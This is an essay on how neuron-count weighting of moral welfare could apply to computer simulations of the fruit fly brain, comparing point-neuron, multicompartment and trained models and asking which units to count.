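# Counting neurons in simulated brains of differing biological detail

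## What neuron-count weighting is and how a neuron can be simulated

Neuron-count weighting compares the welfare of different species by giving more weight to the welfare of animals with more neurons. A living animal's neuron count comes from its anatomy, but it is much less clear what number to use for a computer simulation of an animal. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a good example because researchers have simulated it in many different ways.

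An adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the whole brain, built by Shiu and colleagues, with 127,400 simulated cells. It also describes a model of a courting male, built by Cowley and colleagues, that passes everything the fly sees through a layer of 23 units. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the brain and nerve cord (roughly the fly's spinal cord) with 172,433 units. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* describes a model of a single fly neuron with 2,012 parts, each with its own voltage. Anyone weighting these programs by neuron count would have to pick a number for each, and the results could differ by a factor of several thousand depending on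 the pick.

The problem arises only if a simulation can have welfare, because otherwise its weight is zero however many units it has. Nobody has shown that any existing fly model has welfare, and a large unit count is no evidence that one does. The discussion below is about how much weight a simulated fly would get if it had welfare.

### Weighting by neurons

The moral weight of a being is how much its welfare counts relative to a human's. Neuron-count weighting sets that weight by some rising function of the number of neurons, and the simplest such function is proportion:

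w = N / N(human)

Here N is the number of neurons the animal has, and N(human) is about 86 billion. For the fly, 140,000 / 86 billion is about 1.6 in a million. About 614,000 flies would each have to gain one unit of welfare to match one person gaining one unit.

People use the formula as a multiplier in decisions that affect several species. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, compares raising the welfare of ten humans by two units each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken (86 billion against 220 million), so one unit of chicken welfare counts as 0.002564 human units. The humans gain 20 units and the chickens gain 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564, or 25.64 human units, so the formula should favor the chickens. Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82 and favors the humans, seemingly because the calculation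 left out the factor of two. It would take about 6.1 million flies to match the ten humans.

Making weight proportional to neuron count is an assumption, and Shriver notes that other scaling functions are possible. With a square root, for instance, the fly's weight rises from 1 in 614,000 to about 1 in 780. But any increasing function still gives more weight to the larger count, so changing the function reduces the effect of a disagreement about what to count but doesn't resolve it.

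The count for the real fly isn't entirely fixed either. Zanichelli and colleagues give 130,000 to 140,000 neurons for the brain, and about 166,000 for the brain and nerve cord of a male. Including the nerve cord would raise the fly's weight by almost a fifth. The brain alone seems the fairer comparison, since the human figure also excludes the nerve cord's counterpart, the spinal cord. Either way, the difference is small next to the discrepancies that simulations produce.

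### Why anyone would count neurons

William MacAskill, Scott Alexander, and Budolfson and Spears have all suggested weighting by neurons in some form. According to Shriver, none of them thinks the number of neurons is directly related to moral weight. They treat it as a proxy for something about welfare that nobody can yet measure. Using this proxy still requires some reason to expect the two to correspond, and Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments for this in print. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation for which Shriver wrote the report, identifies three as the strongest.

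One argument for weighting animals by neuron count is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals tend to have more moral weight. Shriver doubts both steps. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and bees have very small brains but can do things researchers once thought required large ones, such as recognising through one sense an object they know through another. On the second step, most people don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even make some suffering milder, since a person in pain can tell herself it will be over soon.

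Another argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or more *valenced* consciousness, meaning experience that feels good or bad. The evidence from human brains is mixed. Some studies found thicker cortex in people who are more sensitive to heat pain, while studies of chronic pain have more often found a loss of volume in the regions that researchers associate with pain. Shriver also cites a 2013 study in which Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to tell from a brain scan whether a person was in acute physical pain. It was right over 90% of the time, but it relied on places where activity fell during pain as well as those where it rose. This seems to be evidence that the pattern of activity matters, and it gives little support to the idea that more active neurons mean more pain.

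In a thought experiment, Shriver replaces one direct connection in a small network of neurons with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, but it now has 62.5% more neurons. If every neuron adds to the weight of the whole, the network has gained 62.5% in moral weight from a change that no test of its behavior could detect. Shriver finds this implausible, but concedes that evolution and development tend to remove neurons that do nothing, so in real animals extra neurons usually do some extra work. That reply seems decent for animals, but it doesn't carry over to programs, because a programmer can add idle units at will and nothing has to remove them.

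The remaining argument is that feeling pain seems to require a minimum number of neurons, because a being would need some representation of its body, some way to register intensity and some link to behavior, all of which take neurons. Shriver accepts this. But a minimum supports a threshold, and it's hard to get from there to a weight that keeps rising with every neuron above it. Someone who thinks these capacities are what matter could also test for them directly.

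Shriver concludes that neuron counts should not be the sole proxy for moral weight, but part of a combined measure that includes evidence about what an animal can do and feel. Shriver also specifies that the count is meant to approximate how much information the welfare-relevant parts of the brain can process in a given time. Understood this way, the method might in principle extend to artificial systems, a comparison Shriver mentions but sets aside as out of scope.

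### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. It receives most of its input on branching fibres called dendrites. If the combined input pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along another fibre, the axon. The spike is the same however far the input exceeds the threshold, and the neuron can't fire again for a short time afterwards. Some neurons signal without all-or-nothing spikes, and certain invertebrates rely more heavily on these.

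A synapse is a contact point between two neurons. When a spike arrives there, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. One neuron often has several synapses onto another, which is why Minnick and colleagues report 35.7 million synapses but only 11.75 million connections in the nervous system they simulated.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers usually cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace every cell through the stack. The first complete connectome of an animal was that of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) gives its size as 302 neurons and roughly 6,700 synapses. The connectome of the adult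 fly brain, which the FlyWire project released in 2024, has more than 50 million synapses.

A connectome does not show how each neuron responds to its input. Modellers who want to run the map as a program have to specify those responses, and they do so in very different amounts of detail.

### Four kinds of model

The option that takes the least computation is to ignore the neuron's shape and treat it as a single point. The program sums all of a point neuron's inputs into one voltage, which drains back towards a resting level, and registers a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold. A model of a whole brain then needs one unit per neuron, with the connectome as its wiring. Shiu and colleagues built their model this way, as did Minnick and colleagues. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran 166,700 point neurons, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, on a single programmable chip.

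Real neurons have a shape, though, and the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A multicompartment neuron allows for this by dividing the cell into connected pieces, called compartments, each with its own voltage, and letting current flow between neighbours. The modeller largely decides how many compartments to use. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives examples of some model cells with 706 compartments and others with 3. The fly neuron with 2,012 compartments is a T4 cell, a type that responds to the direction of visual motion. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations.

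A population unit represents the average activity of a group of cells. *Phenomenological Mesoscopic Models for Seizure Activity* (2020) describes grouping neurons that have similar properties and inputs, then keeping only the mean of their states if those states are closely aligned. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of a larval zebrafish, by Liu and colleagues, that uses such units. Such a model omits individual cells and their spikes, but we can still identify which cells each unit represents.

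A compressed model is a network that reproduces an animal's behavior with fewer units than the animal has neurons. Researchers usually make one by training an artificial neural network on the behavior, which doesn't require any unit to correspond to any neuron. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained a network to control a simulated fly body, partly by reward and partly by having it imitate the recorded movements of real flies, and it learned to walk and fly. Cowley and colleagues also trained their model of a courting male fly on behavior, but each of the 23 units in its middle layer represents one type of cell that carries visual signals towards the central brain. When the training data came from a fly in which they had silenced one of these cell types, they set the matching unit to zero.

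These models also differ in how they are meant to resemble the animal. A behaviorally equivalent model gives the same outputs as the animal for the same inputs over some tested range. A functionally equivalent model also has the same internal pattern of causes and effects at a stated level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar distinction, reserving "emulation" for models that reproduce the internal causes and calling the others "simulations". In ordinary usage both are simulations, and the problem of what to count arises for both.

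### Three meanings of "the number of neurons"

The number of neurons in a simulation can mean at least three things. It can be the number of simulated units, which are the elements that each have their own state and that the program updates separately. It can be the number of represented neurons, which are the neurons of the real animal that some part of the model stands for. Or it can be the number of biological neurons needed to do the work the program does.

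In a living fly, all three counts are 140,000. Each neuron has its own state and stands for itself, and the fly's own neurons do its work. A leaner brain might do the same work with fewer cells, as the five-neuron chain suggests. The counts therefore agree exactly if we count the neurons that flies actually use for that work, but only approximately if we count the smallest number that could do it. Because the counts agree in living animals, people who weight animals by neuron count have never had to choose between the three, and it is unclear which one the arguments for counting neurons are about.

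For programs, the counts differ. The table gives the first two counts and the weights they imply, in millionths of the weight given to a human. The row for the whole brain at 2,012 compartments per cell is the T4 model's figure multiplied by 140,000, because nobody has built that simulation.

| | Simulated units | Represented neurons | Weight by units | Weight by represented neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
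| Living fly, brain only | 140,000 | 140,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Shiu's point-neuron brain | 127,400 | 127,400 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minnick's point-neuron brain and nerve cord | 172,433 | 166,029 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Whole brain at 2,012 compartments per cell (hypothetical) | about 282 million | 140,000 | about 3,300 | 1.6 |
| Middle layer of Cowley's model | 23 | all cells of 23 types | 0.0003 | depends on the size of the types |

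The row for Minnick and colleagues shows a small gap between the number of units and the number of neurons, even though the plan was one unit per cell. Their program simulates 6,404 cells as neurons that their connectome labels as non-neuronal. These cells hold only 0.07% of the output synapses, so they probably have little effect on what the network does, but counting units rather than neurons would add nearly 4% to its weight.

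The hypothetical brain is the more worrying case. If we count its units, its weight is about 3,300 millionths, more than the roughly 2,600 millionths that a living chicken gets from the same formula. Yet it would still be a model of one fly, changed only in how finely somebody chose to divide its cells.

Counting represented neurons avoids that result but works poorly for partial models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) discusses a simulation of the *C. elegans* worm whose neural part covers a circuit of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. This method gives the simulation 45% of a worm's weight, regardless of which 136 neurons it includes. A trained controller like Vaxenburg's is even harder to count because its units needn't represent any neurons. Its count might be zero, or there might be no correct count.

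Simulated neurons are also easy to confuse with the hardware that runs them. Ye's chip has 42 processing lanes, which take turns updating all 166,700 neurons for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, while each neuron has its own entry in memory. Counting lanes would give Ye's fly 42 neurons, but that number describes the chip, and we would learn very little about the fly from it. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes the opposite arrangement, a chip on which users wire several physical neuron circuits together to make one multicompartment neuron. That chip's software calls each circuit an "atomic" neuron and the assembled cell a "logical" neuron.

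Shriver treats neuron counts as a proxy for processing, so the number of biological neurons that would do the same work is arguably the count closest to the proxy's purpose. It is also the hardest of the three to determine, because one would first have to establish how much of a fly's work a given program does. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in the living animal is known, and the network met their preset criterion in 7 of them. The same network, placed in a simulated body, reached 95% of the odor sources. It clearly does some of what a fly's nervous system does and fails to do some of the rest, but no one has a method for converting these results into a number of neurons.

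## Whether a point neuron counts as a whole neuron

In a point-neuron model, the number of simulated units is close to the number of neurons represented, so it is natural to count each unit as one neuron and put that number into the formula. Whether this is right depends on how much of a biological neuron's function a point neuron reproduces, which is easier to judge from the equations.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire equation

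A common kind of point neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for every cell in their model of the fly's brain. Each cell has a voltage v and an input g, which change over time according to two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When another cell sends a spike, g immediately rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells if the sender is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 mV, the cell fires. Its voltage then resets to −52 mV, its input resets to zero, and it can't respond to anything for 2.2 milliseconds.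 The spike reaches the next cells after 1.8 milliseconds.

Suppose a resting cell receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its input jumps to 27.5 mV and its voltage starts to climb, but the input fades too quickly for the voltage to reach the threshold. The voltage peaks at about −47.7 mV about 9 milliseconds after the spike arrives, then decays toward rest. If a second spike arrives through the same synapses 10 milliseconds after the first, its effect adds to what remains of the first, and the cell fires about 3 milliseconds later. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the cell fire.

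The model contains nothing else about the cell. All 127,400 cells share the same constants, so they differ only in their connections.

### How well the fly model predicts real flies

The connections come from the FlyWire connectome, and the strength of each is proportional to its number of synapses. The connectome doesn't directly show whether a cell excites or inhibits others, so Shiu and colleagues relied on predictions of which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. They treated a cell as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They tuned only the 0.275 mV value and took the other constants from earlier work.

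The researchers tuned the model on feeding behavior. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. In the model, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping their overall distribution, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs.

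The researchers also compared the model with live flies. Earlier experiments had found ten classes of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar, and that eight of them activate MN9. In a larger screen, the researchers tested 106 types of neuron, using flies bred so that light switches on a chosen type. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 did.

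The grooming test is perhaps more impressive. Flies clean their antennae when certain touch-sensitive neurons in them become active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the cell, though one might expect both to activate it, and imaging in live flies confirmed the prediction.

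Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure is somewhat inflated because most of the predictions come from the light screen, where most types of neuron don't move the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of the screen's 106 types (95%), but answering "no" for every type would have given the right answer for 87% of them. On the predictions outside the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

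Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that the company Eon Systems had connected this model to a virtual body, and credited the resulting fly with "91% behavior accuracy". In the model's paper, 91% is the share of predictions about two circuits that were correct, not a measure of the fly's behavior. Most of those predictions were about whether particular neurons respond to a stimulus or affect a response, and the figure predates the virtual body.

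The results also depend much more on the wiring than on the exact properties of the cells. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or 30% stronger, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 85% or 88%. Someone who wants to count point neurons as neurons can take this as evidence that simple cells are good enough. But if these tests come out much the same whether or not the cells are accurate copies, passing them is weak evidence that the cells are accurate.

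### What the fly model omits

Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the shapes of the cells and the differences between their receptors. It has no gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), no neurons that signal without spikes, and no neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can act over long distances. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a similar list of omissions, including dendritic nonlinearities (a real cell's branches can combine inputs in ways other than adding them up) and the variety of ion channels, the molecules that let current through the membrane. The model also lacks plasticity, the change in synapses that makes learning possible, as well as hormones and most internal states. A real fly responds differently to the same sugar when it is hungry and when it is full, and the model cannot represent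 this.

We can trace some of the model's errors to these omissions. Activating the neuron type Phantom makes a live fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second cell, which inhibits a third that helps drive feeding. In the live fly, Phantom probably releases the third cell from this inhibition. But no cell in the model fires without input, so the second cell is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect.

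### The argument for counting one for one

The case for counting each point neuron as a whole neuron has three premises:

1. How much a being's welfare counts depends on its functional organization, the pattern of causes and effects inside it, whatever its material.
2. The neuron is the right level of detail for describing that organization.
3. A point neuron plays the same part in the organization as the neuron it represents.

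If all of these are true, swapping neurons for point neurons changes nothing that matters, and a point neuron should count as one.

An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers supports the premise about organization. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The person's behavior never changes, including what they say about their own experience. Their consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, all of their consciousness would depend on one tiny component. If it faded, the person would at some point have lost most of their experience while still functioning normally and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would stay throughout. People who think consciousness is essentially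 biological reject this conclusion. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

Chalmers addresses whether consciousness survives, not how much weight it should get, but his argument carries over fairly well to counting. Suppose we replace a fly's neurons with such devices one at a time and give the devices no weight. Each replacement removes 1/140,000 of the fly's original weight until none is left, even though its behavior and (if Chalmers is right) its experience never changed. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's conclusion and weights by neurons should therefore count each device as one neuron.

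However, those devices duplicate each neuron's behavior *perfectly*. Chalmers also requires duplicates of parts smaller than a neuron, and of parts of the brain that aren't neurons, as far as they are relevant. So the argument doesn't show that the neuron is the right level of detail, and it doesn't support a replacement that reproduces only some of a cell's behavior.

A point neuron may well be a replacement of that kind. Silencing a type of neuron called Usnea makes live flies less likely to extend the proboscis to sugar, but the model wrongly predicted no effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals through neuropeptides, so they suppressed a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides. The flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. If we replaced Usnea in a live fly with a point neuron, which releases no neuropeptides, the fly would probably behave as if the cell were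 missing. Chalmers's argument requires behavior to stay the same at every step, so it wouldn't work for this replacement.

A living neuron with a faulty ion channel is still one neuron, and neuron-count weighting doesn't give less weight to a fly whose cells work badly. One might argue that a simulated neuron needn't work perfectly to count as a whole neuron either. But we can identify a living neuron by looking at it, before knowing how well it works. The only reason to call part of a program a neuron is that it does what a neuron does, so it's hard to see how we could ignore how well it does it.

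Researchers also disagree about the right level of detail. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues call the neuron the basic unit of brain function. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) quotes the neuroscientist Jim Olds asking whether it might instead be the ion channel or the synaptic spine, a tiny bump on a dendrite that receives input. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described it as unresolved which biological details an emulation needs.

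Whether a point neuron counts as a whole neuron may depend on the animal. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argues that a faithful simulation needs both a connectome and a good model of each type of neuron. Humans have far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so most of the information is in the wiring. But the roughly 300 neurons of *C. elegans* fall into about 100 types, and nearly every neuron (with its twin on the other side of the body) may need its own model. If Seung is right, using the same model for every neuron loses more in a worm than in a person, and a fly is presumably somewhere in between.

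Only some of the fly model's point neurons seem to play roughly the same role as the cells they represent, so a count of 127,400 is best read as an upper limit on the number of neurons whose function the model reproduces.

### Simulations the size of a human brain

Shiu's model at least uses a real fly's wiring. Researchers have also built far larger networks of simple neurons without a map of any animal's connections, and counting each unit as a neuron would give some of these as much weight as a person.

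*Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces an account by neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of a simulation that finished in October 2005. The model had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, and represented a sheet of mammalian cortex 30 cm on each side and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. One second of simulated activity took 50 days on 27 processors. *large brain simulations* describes the model as a simpler version of one with multicompartment neurons, so its cells may not all have been strict point neurons. Even if each cell counts as only one unit, the model gets 1.16 times the weight of a person.

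In 2009 a team at IBM under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and ran on 147,456 processors (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009). If each simulated unit counts as one neuron, the simulation has about as many neurons as seven chickens.

Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain project in Switzerland, publicly called the announcement a hoax. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that the simulation used only point neurons, which were "missing 99.999% of the brain". eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* describes a letter in which Markram said that simulating a billion interacting points was no big deal. Modha had already conceded that the model was functionally less powerful than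 a cat's brain, and according to IEEE Spectrum he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale".

Markram's percentage was surely rhetorical, but if we used it as a discount, a point neuron would count as a hundred-thousandth of a neuron. IBM's 1.6 billion units would then count as 16,000 neurons, about a ninth of the number in a fly's brain, and Shiu's simulation of a whole fly brain would count as a little more than one neuron.

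Seung thought the objection also applied to Markram's own project. Blue Brain's cells had hundreds of compartments each, but nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so the project placed synapses at random where the branches of different cells touched. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* adds that neither team's simulation had senses or a way to move, and that the activity in both looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. IEEE Spectrum noted at the time that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Shiu's model later simulated much of that reaction with about 1/12,500 as many units as IBM's.

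The model by Lu and colleagues has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, so counting its units gives it the same weight as one person. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The researchers used scans of one team member's brain, which they divided into 23,863 small blocks averaging 3.6 million neurons each. From the scans, they estimated how likely the neurons in one block are to connect to those in another, and the program then drew individual connections at random according to those probabilities. The scans didn't show which way the connections run, and each simulated neuron receives at most about 1,000 synapses on average, while a real neuron can have 10,000.

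Lu and colleagues judged the model mainly by comparing its activity with blood-oxygen signals from the scanner. The two had an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. However, they had fitted the model using a version with only 200 million neurons, and they report that much larger networks give highly consistent signals. By unit count, the smaller version gets slightly less weight than a chicken and the full one gets as much as a person, but the researchers' main check on the model would hardly distinguish them.

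One of their tests is weaker evidence of valenced experience than it might look. A member of the team rated how pleasant some pictures were, and the researchers used the model's activity to predict the ratings, with a correlation of 0.575. But they had first used scans of that person looking at the same pictures to fit the input to the model's visual area, so the model was continuing a response that a living brain had begun rather than reacting to the pictures by itself.

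Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that its JUPITER machine can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator for a similar number of synapses. Tangermann also relays University of Sussex professor Thomas Nowotny's comment that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

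| Simulation | Neurons in the model | Weight by unit count (human = 1) | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly | 127,400 | 0.0000015 | one fly's connectome |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 0.019 | measurements of how cortex and thalamus connect |
| JUPITER | 20 billion | 0.23 | combined models of smaller brain regions |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 1.0 | random, with probabilities from one person's scans |
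| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1.16 | general anatomy of mammalian cortex |

Shiu's fly is the only model in the table with a complete map of an animal's connections, yet it has by far the lowest weight. If these programs could have welfare, counting units would give a gain for Lu's network about 675,000 times as much weight as the same gain for the fly.

### Whether the wiring has to match

A defender of counting point neurons can reply that units count only if their wiring matches an animal's. On this view, Shiu's model still has 127,400 neurons and Lu's has few or none, because none of its units has the connections of a particular human neuron. This view also plausibly excludes the units in Shiu's shuffled networks, which have as many units as the original and the same overall distribution of connection strengths but almost never turn the taste of sugar into a movement.

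This repair is a major departure from using the neuron count alone, though. A large number of neurons is no longer enough, and somebody has to check how a program is organized before counting anything. The count then only compares the sizes of programs that pass. This is close to Shriver's view that neuron counts should be one part of a combined measure.

The requirement is also hard to state. Lu's wiring is random within limits taken from a real person's brain, so it matches a human's at the level of blocks but not of cells, and the requirement would have to specify how detailed a match is enough. Matching an existing animal also can't be quite what matters, since an animal of an unknown species would have welfare even if we had nothing to compare it with. The defender probably means that the wiring has to perform the kinds of functions that an animal's wiring does. But then we need to know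 which functions matter for welfare, and the neuron count was supposed to be a proxy for that.

I think the most damaging concession is the one about the cells. The reason to demand the right wiring is that wiring is part of the functional organization, but so is what each cell does with its input. Someone who rejects Lu's network because its connections are too coarse therefore needs a reason not to reject Shiu's because its cells are too simple.

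### Units that never fire

Even a model with the right wiring may leave most of its units idle. When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times per second, 45 of the 127,400 cells became active. At 200 times per second, 455 did, which is less than 0.4%. No cell fires without input, so the other 126,945 sent no signals, and deleting them before the run would not have changed any of the spikes.

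If only active units count, the fly's weight falls by a factor of at least 280, and it rises tenfold as the taste of sugar gets stronger. The rise seems wrong because it would count intensity twice. A stronger taste might be a more intense experience, but the formula already includes intensity in the amount of welfare, which it multiplies by the weight.

Neuron-count weighting has never excluded a living animal's quiet neurons, and there is a decent reason to include the model's too, because a unit that is silent during one stimulus may respond to another. At levels of stimulation that activate MN9 equally, sugar activates 377 cells and water activates 391, but only 250 cells respond to both. The functional organization in Chalmers's argument also includes how each part would respond to different input, so a silent unit is still part of it. Shriver's reason for counting neurons also supports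 including silent units, because it concerns how much information a brain *can* process.

This reason doesn't cover a unit that no input could make fire, such as one with no incoming connections. The unit has a voltage and takes up memory, but it has no effect on the simulated fly. An intermediate case is a unit that would fire only under conditions the simulation can never provide, such as a hormonal signal that the modeller left out. A living fly would use that neuron when its condition changed, but the simulated fly never will, so it seems more reasonable to leave it out of the simulated fly's count.

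## Whether detail inside a neuron adds to the count

Modellers can address some of the objections to point neurons by simulating the inside of each cell. This usually makes the model more like the animal, but it also makes counting harder, because a multicompartment neuron has many voltages where a point neuron has one. Some of the extra voltages belong to parts of the cell that work separately, while others exist only because the modeller wanted a more precise answer.

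### How a multicompartment model works

To build a multicompartment neuron, a modeller starts with the cell's shape and cuts it into short pieces. The program treats the voltage as uniform within each piece and works out how it changes from the currents flowing in. For piece i, the equation is:

C_i dV_i/dt = g_i (V_rest − V_i) + I_i + Σ_j g_ij (V_j − V_i)

C_i is the capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The first term on the right is the leak that pulls the voltage back towards rest, much as in a point neuron. I_i is the current through the piece's own synapses and ion channels. The last term adds up the current between the piece and each neighbouring piece j, which flows from the higher voltage to the lower. The shorter and thicker the connection, the larger g_ij is. The program updates every piece, moves forward by a fraction of a millisecond and repeats.

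The last term determines how far the cell behaves as a single unit. If every g_ij is very large, the pieces all have nearly the same voltage, and one compartment would work about as well. If every g_ij is zero, the pieces don't affect each other, so they are in effect separate cells. Real neurons are somewhere in between.

### Compartments that only improve the arithmetic

Suppose we hold one end of an unbranched dendrite at 10 mV above rest and calculate the voltage at the other end, which is sealed. The dendrite is one length constant long, which is the distance over which a steady voltage in a very long fibre falls to 37% of its starting value. If only the leak acts on the voltage, the exact answer is 6.481 mV. A model with one compartment gives 6.667 mV, one with 10 gives 6.483 mV, and one with 100 gives 6.481 mV.

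Dividing the same dendrite into 100 compartments instead of 10 changes the answer by about 0.03% but multiplies the number of simulated units by ten. These compartments are *numerical*, meaning that the modeller chooses how many to use and adding more brings the solution closer to the exact one. The 2,012 compartments of the T4 cell are at least partly of this kind, which is why it seemed wrong for them to make a simulated fly count for more than a chicken.

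Modellers can also simplify a detailed cell. *An Efficient Analytical Reduction of Detailed Nonlinear Neuron Models* (Amsalem et al., 2020) describes a tool for this called Neuron_Reduce. It replaces each main dendrite and its branches with one unbranched cylinder, then moves every synapse to the point on the cylinder where a current would affect the cell body as it did in the original. The reduced cell's voltage and spikes stay close to those of the detailed one, and the simulation runs 40 to 250 times faster. If the count were based on compartments, the reduced cell would count for much less than the detailed one, even though it would send nearly the same spikes to the rest of the brain.

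Neuron_Reduce preserves the effect of each synapse on the cell body. This is sensible if the cell sends its output from there, as most textbook neurons do. The simplification could be badly wrong for a cell whose branches send their own output, and flies have at least one such cell.

### Parts of a cell that compute separately

A fruit fly's eye has about 700 facets, each with a column of cells in the brain that processes changes in the light at that point. A cell called CT1 contacts every column in two brain regions, one for light edges and one for dark edges, so it has about 1,400 contact areas. The Max Planck Society's *Multitasking with perfection* points out that this arrangement ought to ruin the fly's vision. If signals from different columns mixed inside CT1, the cells that receive its signals would lose the image.

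Matthias Meier and Alexander Borst tested whether signals mix between CT1's terminals. According to the abstract of their 2019 paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Multitasking with perfection*, they showed flies visual stimuli while measuring calcium, a sign of activity, in neighbouring terminals. Each terminal responded to its own part of the visual field and acted as an independent unit. Their computer model of the cell suggests that this is because the fibres joining the terminals are about 100 nanometres thick and loop so much that they are about ten times longer than necessary. Both features raise the electrical resistance, so g_ij in the equation above is close to zero.

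These 1,400 areas are *functional* compartments, and a modeller doesn't choose their number. A point neuron standing in for CT1 would have one voltage for the whole visual field, so it would mix signals that the real cell keeps separate. A model with 1,400 separate point neurons would be a much better copy of CT1 than a model with one, but it would have 1,400 simulated units for one represented neuron. Here the larger number seems to be the better description of what the cell does.

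There is a decent case for counting functional compartments if, as Shriver suggests, neuron counts stand in for how much information a brain can process. If a second fly had 1,400 small cells in place of each CT1, connected to the same columns and doing the same work, weighting by neuron count would give it more weight than the first, but it's hard to say what its extra cell bodies would add. Meier notes that CT1 "saves cell bodies", though he doubts that this is the only reason for its shape.

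A fly has two CT1 cells, one in each hemisphere, so counting their parts separately adds only 2,798 to a total of about 140,000, or 2%. The correction would be larger if many cells were like CT1, but the Max Planck researchers describe it as an extreme example of a rare type. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* cites estimates that neurons serving a single column of the medulla, one of the fly's visual regions, probably perform only one computation each. It also cites a type of neuron, PEN2, that responds entirely differently in two parts of the brain, so each one might count as two units.

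Compartments can also be only partly independent, so their number isn't always as clear as it is for CT1. Amin, Apostolopoulou and colleagues, in *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body*, studied APL, a large cell in a part of the fly's brain that handles smells. Neurons called Kenyon cells excite APL, and it inhibits them in return. Activity spreads poorly through APL, and the wiring suggests that a typical Kenyon cell inhibits itself through APL more than it inhibits any other single Kenyon cell. But it still inhibits the others to some extent. APL therefore counts as more than one unit but fewer than one per Kenyon cell, and any whole number would depend on how much leakage between parts we are willing to ignore.

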